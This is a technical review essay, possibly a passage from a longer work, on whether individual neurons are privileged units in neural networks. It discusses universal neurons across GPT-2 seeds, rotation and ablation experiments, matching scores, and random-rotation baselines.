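- Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context. Some respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, and another to medical text.

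Gurnee and colleagues focused on universal neurons, so their tests don't show how many of the other neurons have an equally clear meaning. The evidence that universal neurons are meaningful and the others aren't is therefore weaker than the evidence that the two groups differ in skew and kurtosis.

### Similar roles without matching neurons

Besides using activations to see what neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues studied how neurons affect the model's output. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers had one of three effects. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons raise the scores of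 one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. For instance, some separate tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

When the same analysis was applied to all neurons, the five seeds of GPT-2 medium looked very similar. In each, prediction neurons became increasingly common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons became much more common in the last layers. So the seeds have similar proportions of each kind of neuron at each depth, even though few of their individual neurons match. This makes it harder to conclude from a low match rate that the networks have learned different things.

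Gurnee and colleagues think a model may use several neurons with partly independent errors to make one prediction, such as whether the next token is a year. Models trained from two different seeds could have equally good groups of such neurons, even if no neuron in one group closely resembles any neuron in the other.

Other neurons have effects that their activations would not reveal. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large weights but hardly changes the score of any token directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that fixing its activation at higher values lengthened the vector that enters the final normalization step. The normalization then shrank the part of the vector that determines the scores, which made the model less certain of its prediction but mostly preserved the ranking of tokens. A second neuron, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine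 similarity of −0.886), made the model more certain. GPT-2 small contains a more extreme pair. Other neurons can effectively switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by making it attend to the first token of the text.

In these cases, a single neuron does seem to be the right thing to study. They support a moderate form of the argument from low match rates, in which a few neurons are natural units and most are not.

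### Near-duplicates within one network

Some universal neurons resemble others in the same network. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. This surprised them, since one neuron with larger output weights could do the work of two. They consider several explanations:

- The penalty on large weights encourages the network to spread a computation over several neurons.
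- Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, encourages redundancy. In these models, however, it acts on the output of the feed-forward layer and not on the neurons themselves.
- Some of the neurons were useful earlier in training and have remained.
- The neurons agree on common features but respond to different sets of rarer ones.
- The neurons compute the same feature with independent errors, and their average is more accurate than any one of them.

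Few of the near-duplicates had nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as support for the last two explanations. If the neurons differ in their rarer features, two neurons can be highly correlated without representing the same things, within a network and presumably also between seeds. A universal neuron and its match in another seed might then both respond to commas but differ in many of their other features.

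Near-duplicates can also inflate the count, because the search lets several neurons share one partner. Ten near-duplicates in model a can add ten to the total even if model b has only one such neuron. The number of distinct functions that recur is therefore probably smaller than 1,253.

### Removing the universal neurons

A match rate gives every neuron equal weight. If the few neurons that recur across seeds have most of the effect on the model's predictions, a low rate is weaker evidence against the neuron basis than it appears. Nandan and colleagues tested this by setting the outputs of chosen neurons to zero and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over possible next tokens, averaged over positions in the text. P is a token's probability before the intervention and Q is its probability afterwards,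 so the divergence is zero if nothing changes.

Removing all the universal neurons, under 6 percent of the total, substantially changed the model's predictions and increased its error. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect at any checkpoint. When Nandan and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time, universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, which fits with the many word detectors that Gurnee and colleagues found there.

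Nandan and colleagues describe the second intervention as removing all non-universal neurons. If they did remove all of them, then about 94 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers contribute almost nothing, which is hard to believe. They also call these neurons controls, so they may have removed only a sample. Either way, the result needs replication. If it holds up, the few neurons that recur matter much more than their number implies. Nandan and colleagues describe these recurring neurons as core components of what the model has learned.

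### An earlier negative result in image networks

Low agreement between seeds is not peculiar to language models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared image networks of two convolutional designs, VGG and ResNet, with five differently initialized copies in each experiment. They allowed groups of neurons to match as well as single ones. A group X in one network matches a group Y in another if each neuron's activations are close to some weighted sum of the activations in the other group. For a neuron x in X, the condition is

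dist(zₓ, span(Y)) ≤ ε|zₓ|,

where zₓ is the list of the neuron's activations over all inputs, span(Y) is the set of all weighted sums of the activations in Y, and ε is the tolerance. The same must hold for every neuron in Y. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with both layers complete, deletes every neuron that the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance, and repeats until no more deletions are necessary. The score is the share of neurons left.

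For most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero, even though the networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified between 91 and 95 percent of the images correctly. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters in the first filters and to the need for accurate networks to produce similar outputs. Even in these layers, they found very few matches between single neurons or small groups.

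Their criterion is strict. For a pair of single neurons, a tolerance of 0.5 requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, and smaller tolerances require a higher one. Many of the pairs that Li and colleagues counted as reasonable matches in AlexNet would fail this criterion.

The near-zero scores also don't count against neurons in particular. If two layers had exactly the same geometry but randomly oriented axes, each neuron in one would be a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, so the algorithm would delete nothing and the score would be 1. Scores near zero must therefore come from a difference in the activations that no rotation can remove. Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks had learned completely different representations or whether matching subspaces is a poor measure of similarity.

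### From few matches to a verdict on neurons

In their January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues call their result further evidence that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that June, they omit this conclusion and write only that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons pass a certain threshold of universality. The main results are the same in both versions, so the evidence is no weaker, but anyone who wants to cite the stronger claim has to cite the preprint.

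Even the stronger claim is about whether single neurons are useful to study, which depends mainly on whether features align with them. It is not a claim that the architecture and training treat the neuron axes like any others. Whether a low match rate would show such equal treatment depends on whether privileged axes have to recur across seeds.

Low match rates would count more strongly against the neuron basis if some other set of directions recurred more often than neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with a dictionary of learned features, which can contain more directions than the layer has neurons and may come closer to the features the model uses. Nandan and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2025), who learned such features with sparse autoencoders and found significant alignment between different models. Neurons would look like poor units if learned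 features matched far more often in the same five seeds of GPT-2, by the same standard. If learned features matched just as rarely, the low rate would more likely mean that the seeds had learned different features.

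## The case that a basis can be privileged without being shared across runs

Brown and colleagues argue that privileged axes don't have to recur across seeds. A network may depend on its own neuron axes even if another seed would have produced different ones. They tested for dependence by rotating the layers of a single trained network, and for recurrence by comparing networks trained from different seeds.

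### Rotating the layers of a trained network

The rotation experiment used a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images with 92 percent accuracy. It had three steps:

1. Multiply the first layer's pre-activations A₁ by a random orthogonal matrix O₁, so that the nonlinearity receives O₁A₁.
2. Freeze this layer, so that its weights can no longer change, and retrain all the later layers on the same images.
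3. Rotate the second layer with a new random matrix, freeze it too, retrain the layers after it, and continue in this way through the network.

Retraining could completely undo the rotation in a linear network, but not in the Myrtle-CNN, where accuracy fell significantly. The drop grew as the rotations reached deeper layers.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues also retrained the later layers on top of early layers with random weights. The error rose by about as much as it had after the rotations. Rotating the trained layers therefore cancelled most of the benefit of training them.

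Random weights in the first few layers do little harm, so neither change mattered much there. Rotating and freezing one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, again with a larger effect in deeper layers, so the damage there was not just an accumulation of small losses. But some of the trend with depth may simply be because a deeper layer has fewer layers after it to compensate for the rotation.

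The rotation has to come before the nonlinearity, because the next layer could exactly undo a rotation that came after it, as in a linear network. Khosla and Williams rotated activations they had already recorded, which affected the comparison between two networks but not what either network computed. Brown and colleagues changed the computation. Their experiment involves only one network, so its evidence for a privileged basis doesn't rely on matching neurons.

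### Wider networks and the same low correlation

To find out whether different seeds lead to the same basis, Brown and colleagues used a score that they call permutation-correlation:

max over p of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎).

This is the one-to-one matching that Li and colleagues used, but with covariance (the numerator of the Pearson correlation) in place of correlation. Xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the first network, and p assigns it a partner in the second. If every neuron has variance 1, the sum divided by the number of neurons is the average correlation of the matched pairs, so a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

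One theoretical reason to expect higher scores in wider networks is that the randomness of the initial weights averages out in an infinitely wide layer, so all seeds effectively start from the same network. Brown and colleagues therefore compared copies of ResNet20 at increasing widths, up to 32 times the standard one. The copies differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Permutation-correlation, averaged over the layers, stayed almost constant. If different seeds do converge on the same neurons at some width, that width must be far more than 32 times the standard.

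This result seems to conflict with research on linear mode connectivity. Two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly mode connected if every network on the straight line between them, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, performs about as well as the endpoints. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along that line exceeds the weighted average of the endpoints' losses.

Reordering a network's neurons can create a barrier. For example, a network with two hidden neurons computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, when its incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to (−1, 1) and leaves the function unchanged. But halfway between the two versions, all the weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Putting the neurons back in the same order removes the barrier.

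Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the neurons of independently trained networks before interpolating between them. On CIFAR-10, the loss barriers for VGG16 and ResNet20 fell to zero as the networks became wider. The flat permutation-correlation suggests that wide networks still differ in more than the order of their neurons.

Brown and colleagues attribute the falling barrier to robustness to noise. Mixing in weights from an unrelated network has the same effect as adding noise, and a wide network may tolerate this noise even if none of its neurons have counterparts in the other network. Two further results support this explanation. The barrier also fell with width when they interpolated without reordering any neurons. When they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size, the loss of accuracy shrank with width too.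 The random network had learned nothing, so shared learned neurons can't explain that improvement.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, later found the same thing in more detail. They averaged the weights of wide, independently trained networks and measured how far accuracy fell below that of the originals. For a VGG-11 of 16 times the standard width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.3 percentage points without reordering the neurons and by 7.0 points after the usual reordering. For a ResNet20 of 32 times the standard width, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1 points. The results varied a lot between runs, so they don't show that reordering does harm. Accuracy also stayed high after random reorderings.

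According to Ito and colleagues, only a small share of the neurons in such wide networks are strongly active, and these are mostly different in the two networks. Suppose network A recognizes cats with a neuron that detects fur, network B uses a different neuron that detects whiskers, and each network's remaining weights are zero. Averaging the weights halves the incoming and outgoing weights of both detectors. The merged network contains both, each with a quarter of its original effect, and still recognizes cats.

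On this account, the merged network combines the predictions of both networks, so the second is not really noise. This depends on how the networks are trained. With a weaker penalty on large weights, the active neurons overlapped more and large barriers returned. Either way, easy interpolation between two networks is poor evidence that their neurons match.

Brown and colleagues conclude that networks do not converge to a unique basis, which is true if it means that permutation-correlation is well below 1. But they did not compare the score with a random-rotation baseline, and copies of ResNet20 scored above that baseline in Khosla and Williams's experiment. In language models, de Varda and colleagues found an alignment score of 0.30 between the native axes of two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds. A full random rotation lowered the score by about as much as the average drop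 of 0.02 for pairs of different models. The bases of different seeds are therefore partly shared, and Brown and colleagues' result is not evidence that they are unrelated.

### Two good bases for the same task

A network can depend on its axes even if many other sets of axes would have worked equally well. For example, two different networks, each with two hidden neurons, can output 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A has the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and adds them. Network B has ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first.

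| Input | A, first neuron | A, second neuron | B, first neuron | B, second neuron | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks give the right output on all four inputs, but their match rate is zero at any positive threshold. Across those inputs, each neuron in A has a correlation of 0 with B's first neuron and −1/3 with its second.

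If we rotate the pre-activations of each network by 45 degrees, from (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), neither network can produce the required outputs, even if the output weights adapt. In network A, the input (0, 1) has pre-activations (−1, 1), which become (−1.41, 0). The ReLU turns these into (0, 0), the same vector that the input (0, 0) produces, so the network must give both inputs the same output. In network B, the hidden vectors become (0.71, 0) for the input (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) for the two inputs that need an output of 1, and (0.71, 2.12) for (1, 1). These three points lie on a straight line, and no weighted sum can give the middle one the highest output.

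So there are two good bases with no neurons in common, and the same rotation ruins both. A rotation of only 10 degrees would not, because new output weights would restore the right answers in both networks. But in a layer with hundreds of neurons, a random rotation leaves nearly every new axis almost perpendicular to each of the old ones, so rotations small enough to correct this way are extremely rare.

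Networks A and B give the same outputs on the four inputs in the task, but at (0.5, 0.5) A gives 0 and B gives 1. They have learned different functions that fit the data equally well, which is probably the usual reason the neurons of two seeds differ.

Two sets of ReLU neurons can also compute exactly the same function on every input. In an example from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, one network computes

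ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6,

and the other reverses every sign inside the ReLUs and subtracts 10 instead of 6. At (3, 1), the activations are 2, 0 and 0 in the first network and 0, 4 and 2 in the second, and both output −4. The example works because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the resulting differences happen to add up to a constant.

Such coincidences are exceptional in networks with one hidden layer. Ramakrishnan proves that any setting of the weights has another arbitrarily close to it where reordering and positive rescaling are the only ways to get the same function from different neurons. Deeper networks allow more ways, because every layer after the first hidden one receives only non-negative inputs. Some neurons in these later layers may therefore never reach the bend in the ReLU, and they act as linear neurons. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner,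 Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that other neurons in such a layer can become active on the opposite side of their boundaries if the linear neurons compensate.

### Repairing a layer or learning in another basis

A weakness of the rotation experiment is that it doesn't test whether training could have arrived at an equally good network in another basis. The network learned its features while the nonlinearity acted along particular axes. Brown and colleagues then rotated the features and prevented the layer from adapting, which tests whether the later layers can repair the damage.

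It almost certainly could have. With Gaussian initial weights, rotating a layer before training is equivalent to choosing another seed, so on average it does not hurt performance. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives a related result for a network's inputs. Rotating all the inputs before training makes gradient descent rotate the weights of a fully connected first layer in the same way, so every product of weights and inputs stays the same. Rotating the inputs after training, with the weights frozen, would change those products.

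Training can also settle along different axes if the nonlinearity acts along them. Bird replaced the usual elementwise function with functions that favour other directions, and the trained activations clustered only around those directions. The algebra also supports this. If one rotates the pre-activations A to OA and replaces the nonlinearity σ(z) with Oσ(O⁻¹z), the layer outputs Oσ(A), and the next layer can remove the O exactly. So the original experiment disturbed the fit between the learned features and the axes of the nonlinearity.

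The objection is therefore right about what the experiment tests, but it doesn't defeat the argument. Brown and colleagues need only show that a trained network depends on its axes, and the failed repair shows this. The evidence that other bases would have worked comes from the other seeds, which reached similar accuracy with largely different neurons. The objection does weaken their stronger remark that one cannot use an arbitrary basis for the network. They showed this only for features the network had already learned, not for those it might have learned in another basis.

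A useful follow-up would be to rotate a trained layer and then train the whole network again, including that layer. Accuracy would probably recover. If the recovered neurons matched the original ones, training would seem to favour those particular axes; otherwise, the same network would have found a second good basis.

### Tasks that leave only one choice of axes

Privilege and convergence might still go together when a task is hard enough. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a theorem to this effect in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's pre-activations into the other's at two successive layers. The nonlinearity between the layers bends the activations along the neuron axes. If the two networks' axes were not aligned, the bends would be in different places, and no linear map could relate the networks after the nonlinearity.

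The theorem covers only the neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its value before the ReLU is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and its outgoing weights are not all zero. If every network of the same design needs at least m such neurons in a layer to reach a given loss on the task, and the first network's layer has d neurons, then at least a fraction m/d of that layer's axes must match axes in the second network. For example, if the task requires 60 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60 percent of the axes must match. When every neuron is necessary, all the axes match, and Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks cause privileged axes.

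Networks A and B in the example above don't meet the condition. A's pre-activations depend on x₁ − x₂ and B's on x₁ + x₂, so no linear map connects them. Ramakrishnan's two networks do meet it, and all three of their neurons match under the theorem, which holds even if an axis reverses direction. Matching neurons by the correlation between their activations would miss all three, since a neuron and its reversed partner are never active on the same input.

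The theorem's relevance to real networks depends on how much spare capacity they have. If a layer becomes 32 times as wide while m stays the same, the guaranteed share of matches falls by a factor of 32. This is compatible with ResNet20's flat permutation-correlation, although a lower bound can't explain it. The exact theorem also assumes a perfect linear relation, which trained networks almost never have. Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions, but Brown and colleagues didn't measure how close their networks came to such a relation.

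### Giving every neuron a different role by design

Neurons in an ordinary layer are interchangeable, so there is no reason for a comma detector to appear at the same position in every seed. Some architectures remove this symmetry. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether removing it is enough to make neurons identifiable, so that training assigns the same features to the same neurons in every run. The paper concerns permutations of neurons, not rotations of the basis, so it does not test whether neuron axes are privileged. It does show that a difference built into an architecture need not determine what training does.

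In these architectures, the weights are F + D⊙W, where W is trainable, D multiplies each trainable weight by a fixed number, and F adds fixed weights. One design holds some of each neuron's incoming weights constant, with a different subset for each neuron. Reordering the neurons then no longer gives an equivalent network, so the permutation symmetry is formally broken.

When the constant weights were all zero, straight interpolation between two runs still met a high barrier, and reordering the neurons lowered it about as much as in ordinary networks. Features had evidently still ended up at different positions in the two runs. When the constant weights were large and random, interpolation without reordering worked well in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and to some extent in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

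Low barriers alone would be weak evidence of matching neurons, but Bürgin and colleagues also correlated the neurons' activations across runs. With large constant weights, pairing each neuron with the one at the same position in the other run gave correlations nearly as high as the best possible pairing, and much higher than a random one.

Fixing some weights at zero has little effect because the inputs to a layer are usually correlated. If a neuron has no connection to one pixel, it can often recover that pixel's value from others. Two neurons with different missing connections can still compute the same functions on the actual data, often with weights of similar size. Fixing weights at large constants has more effect, because the trainable weights have to become large to cancel them, and training tends to avoid large weights. Each neuron then needs larger weights to compute some features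 than others.

The data still matter when the constant weights are large. Bürgin and colleagues tested 64 neurons with such weights and varied the number of independent directions in the inputs. Halfway between two runs, accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points with two directions, 15.7 with eight and 6.1 with 32. With only two directions, many of the neurons have constant parts that act almost identically on the data, so they remain easy to swap.

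Making neurons identifiable also limits the features that the layer can learn, because the constant weights have to dominate the trainable ones. Fixing a position for every feature would not by itself make two runs learn the same features. Bürgin and colleagues assume that runs often learn essentially the same set and differ mainly in the order of their neurons, but the low permutation-correlation in ordinary networks calls that assumption into question.

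## Whether shared data statistics could produce the matches

The five seeds of GPT-2 medium were trained on the same web dataset, OpenWebText, and Gurnee and colleagues compared them on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile. Commas, digits and French phrases therefore appeared at the same points in every network's input. Any two neurons that respond to the same feature of the text will have somewhat correlated activations, whether or not the neuron axes are privileged. Judging a match requires knowing how large this correlation is.

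### How well arbitrary directions match

Suppose two networks extract the same D independent, equally strong signals from the data, and every neuron in either network is a weighted sum of those signals. After centring and scaling, each neuron corresponds to a unit vector in D dimensions, and the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the vectors point in random directions, the correlations average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√D. With D = 100, a typical pair has a correlation of about 0.1 or −0.1.

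A match is the best of n candidates, though, not a typical pair. The largest of n draws from a Gaussian distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the best correlation is roughly

√(2 ln n / D).

For D = 100 and n = 4,096, the width of a GPT-2 medium layer, this is 0.41. A neuron on an entirely arbitrary axis would find a partner at about 0.4 in every other seed. The table gives the estimate for one layer and for all 24 layers of the model:

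| Shared dimensions (D) | 4,096 candidates | 98,304 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Dividing D by four doubles the estimate, while searching 24 times as many neurons raises it by less than a fifth. In one of these layers, the 4,096 values that enter the GELU are all computed from the same vector of 1,024 numbers, so D can't be much above 1,000 for them.

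The formula is a heuristic that slightly overestimates the correlation. A more exact calculation for 100 dimensions and 4,096 candidates gives about 0.35. For small D, the formula gives impossible correlations above 1. The variant √(1 − n^(−2/D)) avoids this and gives 0.90 for 10 dimensions.

Its assumptions are also stronger than anything true of a real layer, where some signals are much stronger than others. A common way to allow for this is to use an effective dimension, D = (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal directions. A hundred equal variances give D = 100. But if one direction has half the total variance and the other 99 share the rest, D is only about 4. (Correlations between random directions are then far from Gaussian as well, so the estimate is very rough.)

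The calculation also assumes that the networks share all their variance. If only half of each neuron's variance comes from shared signals, the estimate halves, from 0.41 to about 0.20. How much is shared depends on where in the layer it is measured. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a measurement by Thobani and colleagues on several seeds of an AlexNet-like network. A linear map could predict one seed's values from another's quite well before each nonlinearity but much worse after it. Prediction improved again once the next layer's weights were applied. So the assumption is more reasonable for pre-activations than for activations.

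Some evidence suggests that D is small in image networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks that differed in architecture, task and training data, and found that the networks share a set of latent dimensions. Reducing a network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions made little difference to its similarity to human brain scans. But those dimensions might account for only a modest part of a layer's variance. If they accounted for nearly all of it, neurons on arbitrary axes would match at about 0.9, and a raw correlation of 0.8 between two seeds would not be evidence of a privileged basis.

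The estimate also helps interpret an older result from Li and colleagues, who found that the worst-matched neurons in the first layer of AlexNet correlated at about 0.3. The formula gives 0.31 for 96 candidates and 96 equally strong dimensions, the most that 96 neurons can span. Those neurons therefore match no better than arbitrary directions might, but the pairs with correlations close to 1 are far above that value.

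Untrained networks show the effect of shared inputs more directly. Brown and colleagues found that two networks with random weights had a higher permutation-correlation than two trained ones, at all but the narrowest widths. Random networks have learned nothing from the data, so their similarity must come from passing the same images through the same architecture. Brown and colleagues treat this as evidence against convergent learning. That seems too strong, since training could increase the number of strong dimensions, which would lower the chance correlation even if some axes became aligned. But the result does show that a raw matching score can't be taken as a measure of shared axes.

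### What a rotation baseline can show

Rotating one network's activations keeps everything that the two networks have in common through the data, apart from the position of the axes. Whether a better score on the native axes is evidence of privilege depends on a symmetry argument:

1. Suppose that the architecture, the loss, the initialization and the optimizer all treat the rotations of a layer alike.
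2. Then, as in the linear network, the trained activations X are exactly as likely as XQ, for every rotation Q.
3. The second network's activations Y come from an independent seed, so the pair (X, Y) is as likely as the pair (XQ, Y).
4. Any matching score therefore has the same expected value on the native axes as on rotated ones.

If the native score is reliably higher, the supposition in step 1 is false, and something treats the axes differently from their rotations. The argument doesn't mention what the data are like. It holds for photographs, for web text and for a dataset with only two inputs, because Q acts on the hidden layer and leaves the inputs alone. Shared data can't produce an excess over the rotation baseline unless something else has broken the symmetry. (Step 3 would fail if the two runs shared some of their initial weights.)

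The argument also gives an exact test for a single pair of networks, without any assumption about the effective dimension. Under the supposition, the native score is one more draw from the distribution of rotated scores, so the probability that it is higher than the scores of all 99 random rotations is 1 in 100.

In a small example, two networks trained from different seeds each use two neurons to represent two uncorrelated, equally strong features, commas and French text. If the networks are linear, the features lie at a random angle to the neuron axes, and the best one-to-one pairing of neurons across the seeds has an average correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. Randomly rotating one network doesn't change this average. If something aligns each feature with an axis in both seeds, the native (unrotated) score becomes 1, while the rotated score still averages 0.32. The shared data therefore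 account for 0.32 in both cases, and the other 0.68 in the second case needs another cause.

The residual stream provides a partial test, because it carries information from the same training data but has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares seeds of a two-layer transformer and of Pythia-70m, and concludes that two seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation. That is, their feature directions match only after one network is rotated to fit the other. The symmetry argument predicts this for shared data without special axes. Yamins and Nayebi reach a similar conclusion by theory, with an alignment theorem that extends to the neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward layers but not to the coordinates of its residual stream. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found privileged axes in the residual stream of trained models, so the contrast isn't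 absolute.

### Which features the axes represent

Once something has broken the symmetry, the data strongly influence which features the axes represent. A network trained on text without commas would have no comma neuron. *Representation Biases* describes research in which networks represented some features more strongly than others, depending on how complex the features were and how often they occurred in the data. These biases appeared in several architectures and generally persisted under different optimizers and forms of regularization. Networks trained on the same data from two different seeds would have the same biases, and so would tend to represent the same features on any axes the architecture provides.

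Neuroscience has a similar case, in which parts of the human visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places and food. Srivastava and colleagues point out that artificial networks also develop neurons selective for such classes, although these things have no biological importance to a network. The selectivity in the cortex may therefore not reflect their importance to people. One plausible source is the statistics of natural images, together with constraints such as the nonlinearity.

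Finding the same axes in networks trained on different datasets is less informative when the datasets are similar. Khosla and Williams made this comparison with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have different categories but take their images from the same large collection of small web photographs. The two datasets therefore differ much more in their labels than in the edges, colours and textures of their images.

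Data can even make certain directions in activation space stand out, whatever the neuron axes are. If commas and French text occur independently and are both fairly rare, activity along each of their directions is far from Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method that searches for such directions, would find them just as easily in a rotated layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses ICA to compare models, including Pythia-160M and ResNet-18. It measures the error that remains after three kinds of alignment: reordering the coordinates (with sign changes allowed), applying the best rotation and overall scaling, and applying ICA to both models before reordering. The score is

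ICA efficiency = (permutation error − ICA error) / (permutation error − rotation error).

If the errors are 0.20 after reordering, 0.10 after the best rotation and 0.12 after ICA, the efficiency is 0.8. A high value means that the activation statistics are nearly enough to recover a common set of directions, even though the models' own coordinates don't match. Two networks could therefore share every feature direction and have none of them on a neuron axis. If ICA found matching directions in both networks, that would be evidence about the data and the features, but it wouldn't show whether the features lie on neuron axes.

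### Random mixtures and rarely active neurons

The symmetry argument requires a true rotation. Gurnee and colleagues, and later Nandan and colleagues, instead used a random Gaussian matrix, which stretches some directions and almost flattens others, so it doesn't preserve distances.

Using a Gaussian matrix instead of a random rotation matters very little here. Correlation ignores the length of each mixture, and a row of a Gaussian matrix, once scaled to length 1, is a random direction just like a row of a random rotation. The only difference is that the rows of a rotation are exactly perpendicular. The Gaussian rows are independent, which makes them nearly perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, where two such rows typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The highest correlation among thousands of mixtures should therefore be almost the same with either matrix.

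The shape of the mixtures' activations is a more serious problem. As weighted sums of thousands of neurons, the mixtures are nearly Gaussian, unless a few neurons supply most of the variance. A neuron that is silent on nearly every token can't correlate strongly with such a mixture, whatever features the mixture contains. For a neuron that has the value 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the others, the highest possible correlation with a Gaussian variable is

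φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability p, and φ is its density. The neuron reaches this limit only if it is active on exactly the tokens where the mixture is highest.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | Highest possible correlation with a Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |

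Another rarely active neuron has no such limit and can correlate at 1. The baseline that Gurnee and colleagues subtract must therefore be low for rarely active neurons, so these neurons pass the threshold more easily. For example, two neurons might each correlate at 0.75 with their best partners. If the first is active on 1 percent of tokens and has a baseline of 0.20, its excess is 0.55 and it counts as universal. If the second is active on half of tokens and has a baseline of 0.35, its excess is 0.40 and it doesn't count.

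This may partly explain why universal neurons in GPT-2 are active so rarely, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. A baseline is seldom below zero, so a neuron with an excess above 0.5 must still correlate at more than 0.5, on average, with its real partners in four other networks. Neither a Gaussian mixture nor a typical neuron with near-Gaussian activations can correlate that strongly with a neuron that is active on 1 percent of tokens.

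The baseline also remains valid as a test of symmetry. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the neurons would be random mixtures and would also have near-Gaussian activations. That some neurons are active so rarely, even in a single network, is already a sign that the axes differ from their rotations. But the size of the excess over the baseline is harder to interpret, because it combines the similarity of what two neurons have learned with the advantage of having the right kind of distribution.

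### Rotating after the nonlinearity

Both GPT-2 studies mixed the activations after the GELU had acted. This compares neurons whose activations are almost entirely one-sided with mixtures that take large positive and negative values. The ReLU is easier to calculate with. If two pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero and correlate at ρ, the correlation between their ReLU outputs is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (π − 1).

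For ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.43, so the ReLU has removed some of the agreement. The table compares this with the correlation between one ReLU output and the other neuron's pre-activation, which stands in for a two-sided mixture with the same underlying similarity:

| Correlation before the ReLU | Two ReLU outputs | One ReLU output and one two-sided signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
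| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 |

Having the same one-sided shape gives no advantage at 0.5 and below. It does give closely similar neurons an advantage, which is 0.14 for two identical neurons. So the activation function can add to the excess of the best-matched neurons even if a mixture represents the same information equally well. The advantage is larger for neurons with a large negative offset before the nonlinearity, because they are active less often. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have such an offset.

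Khosla and Williams drew exact rotations instead of using the Gaussian matrix, but their main text doesn't specify whether they rotated the activations before or after the ReLU. If they rotated them after it, part of the decline in their curves could have the same cause. The decline would still show that the ReLU acts along the neuron axes, which nobody disputes, but it would be weaker evidence that the networks had learned similar features along those axes.

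### Controls that separate the explanations

A better baseline would rotate the pre-activations of one seed, apply the nonlinearity to the rotated values, and then search for partners. Each candidate would be a neuron the layer could have had if its axes pointed in other directions, and its outputs would be one-sided like those of the real neurons.

In an untrained network with Gaussian weights and no offsets, rotating the pre-activations is equivalent to choosing another seed. The expected excess over this baseline is therefore exactly zero before training, and any reliable excess afterwards comes from learning. Rotating after the nonlinearity doesn't guarantee this, so two random networks could show an excess simply because both apply the ReLU. Brown and colleagues rotated pre-activations, but only in a single network. Applying the rotation to one of two networks with different seeds would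 test matching.

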